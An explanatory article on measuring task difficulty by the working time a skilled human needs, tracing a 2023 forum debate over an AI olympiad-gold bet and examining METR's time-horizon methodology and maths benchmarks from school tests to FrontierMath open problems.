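# Human working time as a measure of task difficulty, from school exercises to transformative research

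## The proposal to rank problems by the time experts need

Human time is the working time that a person with the relevant skills needs to complete a task. Some forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) progress use it to compare very different problems. A pupil who knows the method finishes a school exercise in about a minute, a contestant at an international olympiad may need an hour or two for one problem, and a mathematician may need months for a research question. Forecasters can place all three on a single time scale and mark how far AI systems have come and how far they have to go.

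Without a common measure such as expert time, it is hard to compare the difficulty of school exercises, olympiad problems and research. A teacher marks an exercise right or wrong, olympiad judges award points, and a research project gets no mark, though it sometimes leads to a publication. If a machine scores 90% on a school test, nobody can tell from the score how far it is from doing research. Hours can be used to measure all three kinds of work, and forecasters can use them without settling what difficulty really is, which is a large part of their appeal.

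In May 2023, a few commenters on LessWrong, a web forum where people often discuss AI and its risks, worked out a compact version of the idea under a post about a bet.

### A bet on the olympiad

In *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026* (11 May 2023), the forum member azsantosk announced an even-odds bet with Michael Vassar, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. azsantosk would win if an AI system earned the equivalent of a gold medal on a current International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) paper. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute.

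The research group Epoch AI, in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* (2025), called the IMO the pinnacle of high-school mathematics competitions. Contestants attempt six problems, three in each of two four-and-a-half-hour sessions on successive days. They write out proofs without tools or the internet, and each problem is worth seven points.

azsantosk thought that a great deal hung on the result. Once machines beat people at mathematics, the post argued, nothing else fundamental would remain at which people were better. A defeat would have counted as well: azsantosk promised to conclude in that case that superintelligence was further away. The medal came in July 2025, when experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold according to Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025).

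Long before that, the commenters had begun arguing about what a medal would mean. One doubted that it would mean much, since proving a major theorem unaided takes quite different abilities. Another replied that the problems a contestant must solve for gold are much closer to research than to school mathematics. A former member of the South Korean IMO team agreed that olympiad problems resemble research more than schoolwork, but wrote that the organisers choose problems that students can finish in time and whose intended solutions fit on a page. This limits how hard the problems can be, and research has no such limit. A contestant also knows that the statement to be proved is true, whereas a researcher may spend a year trying to prove something false.

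Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI systems from human feedback, was largely unconvinced by the last point. He replied that having to "prove or disprove" a statement is only about twice as hard as having to prove it, and that a machine can work on both at once.

Christiano (2022), in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, had recorded a public disagreement with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Christiano gave an AI gold medal by 2025 a probability of 8%, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Christiano also wrote that a gold medal might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. An update that large makes sense only if the olympiad is reasonably close to transformative research, meaning research and development whose automation would change the economy or science on a large scale. To judge how close it is, he needed a unit of measurement.

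### Two estimates in powers of ten

He chose the order of magnitude, a factor of ten, as his unit, so a task two orders of magnitude longer than another takes a hundred times as long. Forecasters often shorten the phrase to OOM. The 6 OOMs in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* are a factor of a million.

In the comments on *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*, Christiano estimated that olympiad problems took people two to three orders of magnitude longer than the questions machines could then solve automatically, and that the hardest problems in research mathematics took two to three orders longer again. He guessed that transformative research lay somewhere between olympiad problems and the hardest mathematics. He had worked on olympiad problems, theory and practical research, and judged overall that the olympiad is "significantly easier but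 just not very far away" from productive scientific work.

He considered duration the biggest remaining difference, but not the only one. He wrote that research also involves messier information, and he thought it was "cognitively harder", though by less than the gap between OpenAI's successive language models GPT-3 and GPT-4. He went on to guess how much computing power it would take to close the gap in duration.

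The former South Korean contestant agreed that timescale was a good way to think about the matter and gave six values. The first two columns of the table show this reply. The other two are calculated from it, and the last column depends on an assumption about the unit.

| Kind of problem | Value in the 2023 reply | Orders of magnitude above a school problem | Human time if 1 means one minute |
|---|---|---|---|
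| High-school mathematics | 1 | 0 | 1 minute |
| IMO | 100 | 2 | 100 minutes |
| Typical practical research and development | 1,000 | 3 | about 2 working days |
| Typical research mathematics | 10,000 | 4 | about 4 weeks |
| Transformative research and development | 100,000 | 5 | about 10 months |
| Hardest research mathematics | 1,000,000 | 6 | about 8 years |

These values are one person's intuitions, posted in a comment. The commenter admitted having no first-hand experience of the hardest research problems and took the top value from hearsay. In the same comment, they rated GPT-3 at 1 and GPT-4 at 10.

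The values span too wide a range for an ordinary linear scale. If one millimetre stands for the school problem, the olympiad problem is 10 centimetres from the start, typical research mathematics 10 metres, transformative research 100 metres and the hardest mathematics a kilometre. If that kilometre were shrunk to fit on a page, the first four entries would merge into a single dot. A logarithmic scale gives equal distances to equal ratios, so the marks 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced because each is ten times the one before. The position of a task is the base-10 logarithm of its value, which puts a school problem at 0, the olympiad problem at 2 and typical research mathematics at 4.

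The commenter noticed that the olympiad falls "exactly half way" between school and research. This is true on a logarithmic scale, which treats the step from 1 minute to 100 minutes as equal to the step from 100 minutes to 10,000, or about four weeks of work. On an ordinary scale, the olympiad is only one per cent of the way from school to research. Its position at the midpoint therefore doesn't settle the dispute over which of the two it resembles more.

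The two commenters' estimates differ, although they wrote as if they agreed. Christiano put the hardest mathematics two to three orders of magnitude above the olympiad, and the commenter who replied put it four above. If an olympiad problem takes 100 minutes, the hardest problems take between four weeks and ten months of work by Christiano's estimate, and eight years by the other. The other commenter put transformative research three orders above the olympiad. Christiano expected it to take less time than the hardest mathematics, which he put at three orders at most. So two well-informed people who both favoured the method differed by a factor of ten or more at the end of the scale that matters for forecasts.

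### From ratios to working hours

The reply contains ratios and nothing else. An olympiad problem takes a hundred times as long as a school problem, but no comment fixed the length of either. Setting the unit at one minute is therefore an assumption, though the timetable of the IMO leaves little room for a very different one. Nine hours for six problems is 90 minutes each, the same average that the mathematician Daniel Litt gave in a remark reproduced by Willison (2025). If 90 minutes corresponds to a value of 100, one unit is 54 seconds. (Ninety minutes is the time the contest allows. Few contestants solve all six problems, so the time a solution needs could be longer.)

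A second scale, drawn up independently two years later, uses the same unit. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025) includes a statement from when OpenAI reported the result, in which its researcher Alexander Wei lists how long top human solvers need for problems from four tests. He gives about 0.1 minutes for GSM8K, a set of primary-school arithmetic word problems; about 1 minute for MATH, a collection of high-school competition problems; about 10 minutes for the American Invitational Mathematics Examination; and about 100 minutes for the IMO. His times for MATH and the IMO match the first two rows of the table. The scale also fits Christiano's guess about the machines of 2023, because two to three orders of magnitude below 100 minutes is between one minute and six seconds, the times Wei gives for MATH and GSM8K.

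With the unit at one minute, the rest is division. A working week has 40 hours and a working year 2,000.

- 1,000 minutes are 16 hours and 40 minutes, a little over two days of eight hours.
- 10,000 minutes are 167 hours, just over four weeks.
- 100,000 minutes are 1,667 hours, or ten months.
- 1,000,000 minutes are 16,667 hours, or eight years and four months.

The times in the table are hours of work by one person, so a problem doesn't rank higher just because it stays open for decades while a mathematician thinks about it only on Fridays.

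Changing the unit would multiply every row by the same factor. With a unit of 30 seconds, the olympiad problem would take 50 minutes and the hardest mathematics about four years. With a unit of two minutes, they would take 200 minutes and nearly 17 years, and six olympiad problems would need 20 hours in a contest that lasts nine. The ratios between rows would stay the same, so an argument based only on ratios doesn't need a unit. Comparing the scale with the record of actual AI systems does require one, because researchers report that record in minutes and hours.

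### What the argument assumes

Written out, the forecast behind the scale is short. Suppose that AI systems succeed at tasks up to a human time of *t*, and that transformative research has a human time of *T*. The distance left to cover, in orders of magnitude, is

$$d = \log_{10}\left(\frac{T}{t}\right)$$

For a system that has just mastered the olympiad, the 2023 values give *d* = log₁₀(100,000 / 100) = 3. Dividing *d* by the number of orders of magnitude that systems gain per year gives the number of years remaining. At an illustrative rate of one order of magnitude every two years, that would be six years. The reasoning needs five premises, and people have disputed most of them, some in the thread itself.

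1. People can measure human time. At the IMO a clock hangs on the wall. Research has no starting gun, and the scale does not specify whether the worker is a good student or the leading expert in the field, or whether the years of training count.

2. Human time tracks difficulty. One commenter objected that in some areas of mathematics, research problems are often easier than the harder olympiad problems: someone who knows many earlier results can get far by combining them in fairly straightforward ways, and the slow part is the reading. Olympiad problems are unusual in the opposite direction. Chen (2016), in *Against the research vs olympiads mantra*, takes it as common ground that olympiads and research are different activities, and compares them to table tennis and tennis. Chen wrote this to defend olympiads against the charge of being useless, but it is awkward for a scale that treats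 one as a longer version of the other. Chen has also described what problem-setters look for, which is a new idea that takes little routine work to carry out once the solver has found it. An hour at the olympiad is thus nearly all search for the idea, and an hour of research may be nothing of the kind. Litt, interviewed for Epoch AI's *AI math capabilities could be jagged for a long time* (2026), called research mathematics a "high-dimensional skill", and a line has one dimension.

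3. The ranking holds for machines. A commenter who had done well at mathematics contests and later at designing games thought that it did not. Compared with good game design, contest mathematics seemed to this commenter far easier for a language model to learn than for a person. azsantosk accepted the direction of the difference and doubted its size. If the commenter is right, two tasks with the same human time can lie years apart for AI, and a medal in one of them is weak evidence about the other.

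4. Equal ratios are comparable steps. The formula for *d* counts the stretch from one minute to 100 minutes as equal to the stretch from 100 minutes to four weeks. Nothing in the definition of human time guarantees this. Systems might need a new ability somewhere along the way, for instance to keep hold of a plan for a month, and then one tenfold step would cost far more than the step before it. They might also find the later steps cheaper, if working for a month takes few skills that working for a day does not.

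5. Forecasters can predict how fast machines will cover the remaining distance. For this they need a rate of progress, a reason to expect it to continue, and a value for *T*. The value for transformative research is the softest of the three, since no one has timed a piece of work that the definition picks out only by its effect on the economy or on science. An error of a factor of ten in *T* moves *d* by a whole order of magnitude, which at the illustrative rate above is two years.

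## Whose time is counted, and how it is measured

Few tasks outside contests such as the olympiad come with rules for timing them. Anyone measuring human time has to decide who counts as having the relevant skills, what that person already knows, which tools they may use and how to treat failed attempts. Some of these choices change the measured time by a quarter, and others change it by more than a factor of ten.

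### Who does the work

The evaluation group METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research) times people on software tasks to compare AI systems with them. METR researcher David Rein said in the AXRP podcast episode *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons* that the group looks for people with reasonable expertise in the field. Timing random people off the street would mean little, he said, because they don't do this kind of work in real life.

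That still leaves a wide range. In Rein's example, an experienced data scientist might take a few minutes to write a script of 20 or 30 lines that processes a small table of data, while a junior one might take 15 to 30 minutes. Thomas Kwa, who led METR's original study with Ben West, wrote in a METR note on the study's limitations (2026) that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the professionals METR timed.

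The podcast's host, Daniel Filan, worried that timing only capable people compresses the difficulty scale. Many people can multiply 67 by 34 by hand in a couple of minutes. Far fewer can solve a separable differential equation, a standard calculus exercise, but those who can may take no longer. The two tasks would then have the same human time, though one requires years more schooling. Rein answered that METR wants to leave expertise out because plenty of tests already rank questions by how few people can answer them, and AI systems that solve olympiad problems still fail at everyday tasks. He hoped that time comes closer to measuring the number of actions a task requires, but admitted that this was speculative. METR's convention therefore excludes training time, so a lemma that a specialist with ten years in the field proves in an afternoon counts as an afternoon's work.

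Human times also depend on the tools people use, so the time for a task will fall if the next group of engineers has better ones. METR generally gives people the same instructions and tools as the AI systems. For most of its longer tasks, it discarded attempts in which someone had used forbidden AI tools, but it allowed AI tools for one set of machine-learning tasks.

### METR's timed attempts

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) describes how METR measures the time people need for a task. METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity with about five years' experience on average, most of whom had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They worked in the same computing environment as the AI systems, and METR recorded their screens and audio to prevent cheating. A program scored the results.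 METR paid bonuses for succeeding and for finishing faster than other contractors. It defined the length of a task as the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts.

METR handled the two ends of the range differently. For tasks of less than a minute, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password, its own staff used a web application that started the clock after the general instructions. The usual set-up adds between a few seconds and tens of seconds, which would be longer than a two-second task itself. For a handful of research-engineering tasks, METR gave people eight hours to get the best score they could, and set the task length at eight hours instead of measuring completion time. The pass mark was the average score of those who had worked for seven to nine hours.

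The original study drew on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. METR has since enlarged the collection from 170 tasks to 228. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the larger set and reported that METR typically had about four timed attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid time and used an expert's estimate.

### Averages and failures

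Suppose that three engineers complete a task in one, two and four hours. The ordinary mean is 2 hours 20 minutes. To get the geometric mean, multiply the three times and take the cube root:

$$\sqrt[3]{1 \times 2 \times 4} = 2 \text{ hours}$$

If the slowest engineer had taken 16 hours, the ordinary mean would have risen to 6 hours 20 minutes and the geometric mean only to about 3 hours 10 minutes. The geometric mean suits working times because a few people take many times as long as the rest. It also suits a logarithmic scale, where it is the average of the positions. Kwa and colleagues preferred it because it predicted the performance of AI systems better. The choice makes little difference in METR's data, where ordinary means would be about 25% higher, according to Kwa's note.

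Failed attempts can take much longer. If two more engineers each work on the same task for eight hours and fail, METR's method excludes their attempts and the estimate stays at two hours. Other methods give quite different estimates from the same five attempts.

| Method | Human time |
|---|---|
| Geometric mean of the three successes | 2 hours |
| Ordinary mean of the three successes | 2 hours 20 minutes |
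| Middle value of all five attempts | 4 hours |
| Total hours worked, divided by the number of successes | 7 hours 40 minutes |

The middle value is four hours no matter how much longer than eight hours the two unsuccessful engineers would have needed. The last row uses survival analysis, a branch of statistics that medical researchers use when a study ends before they know every patient's outcome. If an engineer fails after eight hours, we know only that he or she needs more than eight. If the chance of finishing in the next hour is the same however long someone has already worked, the best estimate of the average time is the total hours worked, including failed attempts, divided by the number of successes. Kwa acknowledged that METR's estimates of task length would be longer if it treated failures this way.

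METR ignored failed attempts because many contractors failed for reasons that don't apply to machines, such as boredom or interruptions. The pay scheme also encouraged them to guess quickly or give up and move on to tasks with better prospects. If the two engineers in the example had quit after ten minutes, the figure in the last row would fall to 2 hours 27 minutes, and their failures would be almost no evidence of how hard the task is. Correcting for failures requires knowing why people stopped, and it requires more attempts than METR could afford.

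Failed attempts affect the estimates for long tasks most. Outside the very short tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded, and on the longest tasks the rate was often below half. METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task, yet the length at which they succeeded half the time was only about an hour and a half. Kwa and colleagues consider that figure artificially low because of the pay scheme. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that the bonus for speed also shortens the measured times relative to what a typical person would need.

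Measured times for short tasks err in the opposite direction. METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. A task listed at ten minutes may therefore include as little as two and a half minutes of the work it is supposed to represent.

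### Estimates in place of a clock

Even a single successful attempt gives a rough estimate of a task's length. An analysis of modelling assumptions by METR (2026) compared different people's times on the same task and found that 80% of individual attempts fell within a factor of about three of the task's true length. Under the same statistical model, the geometric mean of four successful attempts would usually fall within a factor of about 1.6. Experts' estimates were a little less accurate than single attempts. When METR checked them on tasks that one person had estimated and others had later timed, 80% were within a factor of four.

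An error of that size is tolerable for one task on a scale whose rows lie a factor of ten apart. It is more worrying when estimates replace measurements over a whole stretch of the scale. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, which introduced the larger collection, states that people had been timed on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR's later analysis adds that the times for most of the longest tasks are probably overestimates. When tasks are ranked by uncertain estimates, those whose times were guessed too high are more likely to end up at the top. METR's method tends to underestimate the length of long tasks that people have completed, while many of its times for the very longest tasks are probably too high. Five timed tasks are too few to tell which error is larger.

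Other research groups rely on estimates even more. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a test of how well AI systems operate a computer, had two annotators give each of 108 tasks a time range, then took the geometric mean of the two midpoints. If one annotator chose 10 to 30 minutes and the other 2 to 5 hours, the task would count as 65 minutes, which is outside both ranges.

### Knowing the project already

The largest measured effect comes from context, meaning what a worker already knows about a project before starting a task in it. Kwa and colleagues timed both the code's maintainers and outside contractors on a few real issues from one of METR's own software repositories. Four issues had times for both groups.

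| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing folder that stops a plot | 5 min | 81 min | 16 | 76 min |
| Reweighting of data in a statistical procedure | 20 min | 113 min | 5.7 | 93 min |
| One half of an issue split in two | 5 min | 69 min | 14 | 64 min |
| Comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 19 | 88 min |

METR summarises the gap as 5 to 18 times. The lower end favours the contractors, since the maintainers judged that the contractor's solution to the reweighting issue still needed changes before they could use it. A factor of 5 to 18 is 0.7 to 1.3 orders of magnitude, or about one row of the 2023 scale. Timing a newcomer instead of an insider could therefore be enough to turn two days of practical research and development into four weeks, the time the scale gives for typical research mathematics.

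Some forecasters have assumed that newcomers take 5 to 18 times as long as insiders even on work that takes months. Others argue that the ratio is so large because insiders brought months of background knowledge to tasks of a few minutes. They expect a task that takes an insider one month to take a newcomer about two months, or perhaps six in an especially difficult area, but not 5 to 18.

METR's figures support this reply. The ratios in the table vary by more than a factor of three, but the differences vary much less, with contractors needing 64 to 93 minutes more than maintainers on every issue. This pattern would arise if contractors first spent about 80 minutes getting to know the codebase and then worked as fast as the maintainers. With the same delay, a job that takes a maintainer four hours would take a contractor 5 hours 20 minutes, a ratio of only 1.3.

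A second comparison supports the same conclusion. SWE-bench Verified is a set of issues from public software projects, for which annotators estimated how long an engineer would need after spending a few hours getting to know the code. METR's contractors, who had no such preparation, took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four issues from the "under 15 minutes" group. On two issues from the group of one to four hours, they took between two and three hours, which was within the annotators' estimate.

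That makes ten issues in all, and none took a maintainer a full day. Longer projects may also require more background, in which case the delay would grow with the task. New employees can take weeks or months, rather than 80 minutes, to become useful. The repository included one longer issue that took a maintainer 235 minutes and would have been a better test, but METR doesn't report a contractor's time for it.

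A fixed delay would also distort the scale for short tasks. Completion times for the folder and the reweighting issue differ by a factor of four for maintainers but only 1.4 for contractors. If AI systems advance from 80-minute tasks to 110-minute tasks, as timed with contractors, the proportional increase may be much larger when measured in maintainers' time.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where the group publishes its current results, advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that a new hire or a freelancer could finish in two hours. It says the times probably overestimate what an expert needs, because professionals know more about their daily work than contractors know about these tasks. This doesn't contradict the warning that ignoring failures makes the times too short, because the same time can be too short for a typical newcomer and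 too long for an insider. The 2023 scale doesn't specify how much context the person has, but a mathematician who says that a research problem takes four weeks most likely means four weeks for somebody already in the field, so comparing that figure with METR's times would compare insiders with outsiders.

### Working hours, calendar time and teams

Kwa and colleagues count a month of human time as 167 working hours, which is also the time that typical research mathematics takes on the 2023 scale. A calendar month has about 730 hours, so confusing working months with calendar months gives an error of more than a factor of four.

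Few people time their work over a month, so researchers sometimes reconstruct working hours from records. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a test of AI systems that gather and organise information from the web, used the editing history of documents that people had made. It treated any gap of more than an hour as a break and added up the remaining sessions, which gave an average of about three hours per task. The rule works for documents, where most of the work leaves a trace, but it would count a 50-minute lunch as work and miss two hours that a mathematician spent thinking before typing a line.

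Work by several people is harder to measure, because their total hours can be large even if no one did a long task. METR requires a task to be a coherent unit of work that people can't trivially split into independent pieces. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems therefore count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. This rule matters especially for AI systems, because a company can run many copies at once.

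METR applies this rule to a needle-in-a-haystack search through ten million words. At 250 words a minute, one reader would need 40,000 minutes, or four months of work, so the 2023 scale would place this dull job above typical research mathematics. A thousand readers could finish it in 40 minutes and ten thousand in four, without knowing what the others had read. The rule rightly stops such tasks from counting as long, but it doesn't give them a new length, because readers can always divide the text further. A search for two contradictory passages would be harder to divide, since the passages might go to different readers.

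Debugging a complex system is METR's standard example of a task that really is long. A system might have 30 faults that each take 20 minutes to fix. If the faults are unrelated, 30 engineers can fix them all in 20 minutes, and the human time is 20 minutes. If each repair exposes the next fault, and the engineer must remember what has already been tried to make sense of it, the human time is ten hours. A timesheet would show ten hours in both cases, so applying the rule requires knowing how the parts of the work depend on each other.

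A proof divided among specialists lies between these cases. Suppose that a mathematician spends two weeks reducing a theorem to three smaller statements from different fields, three specialists work in parallel for four weeks to prove one each, and the first mathematician puts the proof together in a week. The project takes 7 weeks from start to finish and uses 15 weeks of labour. Under METR's rule, this is a single task, because finding the division took two weeks of nontrivial work, but the rule doesn't specify which of the two lengths to use. METR's tasks offer no precedent, since they are all self-contained, whereas most projects that last for months need several people. Kwa describes the quantity METR measures as serial human labour, which suggests one person doing everything in turn, and so does the definition of human time. That gives 15 weeks, provided that the person has mastered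 all three fields. If no such mathematician exists, the figure is hypothetical, and a real specialist in one of the fields would first have to spend years learning the other two.

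## Where exercises, olympiad problems and research mathematics fall

If the unit is one minute, the four mathematical values of the 2023 scale run from a minute for a school problem to about eight years for the hardest research. Each value can now be compared with some figure, but the figures become less reliable as the problems get longer. Computers have timed pupils on school questions. For contests, the best evidence is the time examiners allow, and for research it is mostly mathematicians' guesses.

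### School exercises and contests

The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tests 15-year-olds on computers that record how long each pupil spends on each question. In *Diffusion limit of the 2PL model*, Majumdar and Bhaktha (2026) used the 2018 mathematics answers of 500 Canadian pupils to test a statistical model of accuracy and response time. The median time was 38 seconds on the quickest question and 185 seconds on the slowest. The geometric mean of these two times is 84 seconds, close to the one minute that the 2023 scale implies. However, the data include wrong answers, so pupils who gave up and guessed may have lowered the medians.

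Problems in the MATH collection probably take most people longer than Wei's estimate of about one minute. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, took the problems from American contests and noted that standard school methods don't solve most of them directly. They gave 20 randomly chosen problems to six university students, who each had one hour, or three minutes per problem, and had to calculate by hand. A student who disliked mathematics solved 8, and the two strongest, one of them a three-time IMO gold medallist, solved 18 each. Together, the six students produced 86 correct answers in at most six hours of combined work, or at most 4.2 minutes per correct answer. Wei was describing top human solvers, which may explain part of the difference.

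MATH also covers a wide range of difficulty. Its easiest level includes the opening questions of a contest for younger pupils, and its hardest level includes questions from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which Wei listed separately at ten minutes. AIME contestants have three hours for 15 questions, according to the *Information Overview* from the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which runs the contest. Each answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so contestants don't have to write proofs.

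The AIME allows three hours for 15 questions, an average of 12 minutes each, but the first question takes far less time than the last. AoPS Wiki's *American Invitational Mathematics Examination*, a reference page for contest enthusiasts, puts the first few questions at the level of the qualifying contest and calls the later ones extremely difficult in comparison. Suppose the last question takes ten times as long as the first, and the times grow by a constant factor from each question to the next. For the total to be 180 minutes, the first question must take about 3 minutes, the middle one a little over 9, and the last about 30. The AIME as a whole then belongs at about 10 on the 2023 scale, halfway between school and the olympiad, although the times for its questions span a factor of ten.

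Allotted times also depend on the examiners. The AIME's organisers allowed two and a half hours in 1983 and 1984 and later raised the limit to three, which increased the time per question by a fifth, whether or not the questions had become longer.

The IMO allots 90 minutes per problem, but it reports that only a few of its more than 600 contestants solve all six problems, and in some years just one or none. A contestant who uses all nine hours works three hours per solution if they solve three problems, and nine hours, or 540 minutes, if they solve only one. Even 540 minutes is less than ten times the 2023 value of 100 minutes, so that value holds to within a factor of ten for anyone who solves at least one problem, whether or not time spent on unsolved problems is counted.

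The ratio between the two levels can be checked without choosing a unit. If a school question takes 84 seconds and an olympiad problem takes 90 minutes, the ratio is 64, compared with 100 on the 2023 scale. But the first time comes from ordinary 15-year-olds and the second from some of the world's best young mathematicians. If an olympiad contestant needed only 20 seconds for the school question, the ratio would be 270. If ordinary pupils had to solve the olympiad problem, there might be no ratio at all, because most would never finish. Filan's worry about timing only capable people applies here, because timing different people at each level makes the gaps between levels look smaller.

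### Problems built to resemble research

The 2023 scale has no value for mathematics between olympiad problems and typical research. Test-makers have since filled the gap with problems that require graduate training but have known answers.

*FATE* (2025), a series of algebra tests for AI systems, gave PhD students and postdocs in algebra two and a half hours each to attempt five problems, or 30 minutes per problem. They solved 73% of the problems they attempted from one set, FATE-H, and 21% from a harder set, FATE-X. If they divided their time evenly, they worked about 41 minutes per solution on FATE-H and 143 minutes on FATE-X, though they probably spent longer on the harder problems, which would make the second figure too low. Measured by working time, then, a problem that takes years of graduate study even to approach ranks beside one that a teenager can solve at an olympiad.

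Epoch AI's FrontierMath is a larger collection, with 338 original problems by mathematicians in many fields. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics multiple hours, and those at the upper end take multiple days. That is very roughly 200 to 2,000 minutes.

Epoch AI divides the problems into four tiers, and sources differ on how hard the lower three are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts about a quarter of the problems in these three tiers at olympiad level, half at graduate level, and the hardest quarter at research level, where a problem takes top mathematicians hours or even days. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), which includes a contributor's account of the project, rates the same tiers lower, at advanced undergraduate and beginning graduate level.

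Epoch AI came closest to measuring these times in a competition it held at MIT. *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes eight teams of four or five, about forty specialists and exceptional undergraduates in all. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 questions and could use the internet but not generative AI. Teams solved 19% of the questions on average. Together they produced about 35 solutions in roughly 180 person-hours, or about five person-hours per solution, which fits Epoch AI's "multiple hours".

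The five-hour figure could be too low or too high. Each team solved the questions that suited it and left about four fifths unsolved, and none of the eight teams had specialists in all four advanced fields, so the average over all the questions would probably be longer. But the figure may be too high because it includes all the time spent on failed attempts. Participants who answered a survey afterwards reported spending an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem. The estimate therefore depends heavily on which problems and hours are counted.

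In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of the FrontierMath problems because of errors. Such errors affect the time estimates as well as the scores. If a mathematician estimates that a problem takes six hours but has the wrong answer, the estimate leaves out the time needed to find the mistake.

The hardest tier, Tier 4, has had 43 problems since that revision. According to *Calabi-Yau at 50*, contributors had to invent problems that a professional mathematician would work on, or would hand to a collaborator, an advanced postdoc or an exceptionally gifted student. Each answer had to be a single exact number, so that no one would need to check a proof. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* says the problems can take an expert weeks. One contributor, Bartosz Naskręcki, told Research in Poland (2025) that even a mathematician with a PhD would need at least a month to devise an approach. His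 written solution fills 13 dense pages.

Naskręcki's estimate of a month matches the 2023 value for typical research. But he already knew the solution, and he had been asked for a problem that machines couldn't solve. He described the problem as "buried scientific work" and said that he had put into it everything he had learned as a mathematician. With that background, he could not easily judge how long someone else in his field would need, and it might be much less than a month or much more.

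### Problems that nobody has solved

Epoch AI also maintains a collection of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve. Its contributors guessed how long the mathematician best able to solve each one would need, working full time, for a 50% chance of success. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* reports these guesses for a pilot set of 14 problems. They range from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, or from 2,400 to 1.2 million minutes of work, a factor of 500.

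The longest answer, 3 to 10 years, includes the 2023 value for the hardest mathematics. Christiano thought the hardest mathematics was two to three orders of magnitude above the olympiad, while the former South Korean contestant put the gap at four. Counted from 90 minutes, 3 to 10 years of work is 3.6 to 4.1 orders above, which is closer to the contestant's estimate. This is only weak evidence, because the mathematicians emphasised that their guesses were quite possibly no better than noise. Epoch AI thinks such a wide range still carries a little information, which seems fair for telling weeks from years, but not for telling three years from eight.

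The guesses are so uncertain because they concern a situation that hasn't occurred. The most capable mathematician may be working on something else, and nobody knows for certain who that is. Nobody has a solution whose steps could be counted. Past failures are limited evidence, since the people who failed may have been less suited to the problem or may have given it only their spare time. Contributors estimated that between 2 and 100 mathematicians had seriously attempted each problem, but this doesn't show how many hours they spent.

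Even solving the problem would provide little evidence about whether the guess was right. Suppose a contributor guesses that a problem has a 50% chance of being solved within five years of work, and somebody solves it in six months. If the guess was right and the chance of success is the same in every month of work, the problem still had a 7% chance of being solved within six months. It would take many solved problems to show that the guesses were systematically too long.

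The chance to collect measurements of human time may also be passing, because mathematicians increasingly work with AI. In August 2026, a team solved one of the problems in the collection, which asked for a polynomial with a particular group of symmetries. Epoch AI quotes a team member as saying it would probably be "practically impossible to draw a sharp line" between the human and the AI reasoning. The hours such a team spends no longer measure how long the problem would take people working without AI.

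#### Problems without a solution

According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, very likely at least 10% and probably less than 40% of the problems can't be solved. This is because Epoch AI checks answers with a computer program, which can confirm that an object has the required properties but can't confirm a proof that no such object exists. Some objects may also exist but be too large for the program to handle. In September 2026, Epoch AI withdrew one problem because it was no longer confident that a small enough counterexample existed.

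If a problem has no solution, the time needed to solve it is infinite. This affects the estimates for the other problems too, since a mathematician who starts work doesn't know which sort of problem it is. Let *p* be the probability that there is no solution, and let *T* be the time that gives a 50% chance if there is one. If the chance of success stays constant from month to month, the probability of having solved the problem by time *t* is

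$$(1-p)\left(1-2^{-t/T}\right)$$

Setting this to one half gives the time at which success is as likely as not:

$$t = T\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{2(1-p)}{1-2p}\right)$$

With *p* at 10%, the time is 1.17 times *T*, and at 40% it is 2.6 times *T*, which is still less than half an order of magnitude. Moderate doubt therefore hardly changes a problem's position on a logarithmic scale. Once *p* reaches 50%, the formula breaks down because no amount of work gives an even chance, and the problem can't be placed on the scale.

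Epoch AI did include problems of the second sort. One amounts to disproving the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. When Epoch AI wrote its description of the problem, mathematicians did not agree on whether the conjecture was true, so nobody could tell whether people could solve the problem in a finite amount of time.

Unsolvable problems also make failures harder to interpret. If 30% of the problems have no solution, even a perfect solver would score only 70%, and its failures would not reflect a lack of ability. Ordinary research mostly avoids this because a disproof settles a question as well as a proof does. Christiano's estimate that "prove or disprove" is only about twice as hard as "prove" applies to such research, but not to a test that accepts only one of the two outcomes.

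#### A conjecture open for a century

With a famous old conjecture, it is also hard to decide when to start counting working time. Suppose sixty mathematicians each spend six months on such a conjecture and fail, while others put 200 working years into a new theory for unrelated reasons. When the conjecture is a century old, a specialist in that theory proves it in three years.

| Work counted | Working years | Minutes |
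|---|---|---|
| The successful proof | 3 | 360,000 |
| The proof and the failed attempts | 33 | about 4 million |
| The proof, the failed attempts and the theory | 233 | about 28 million |

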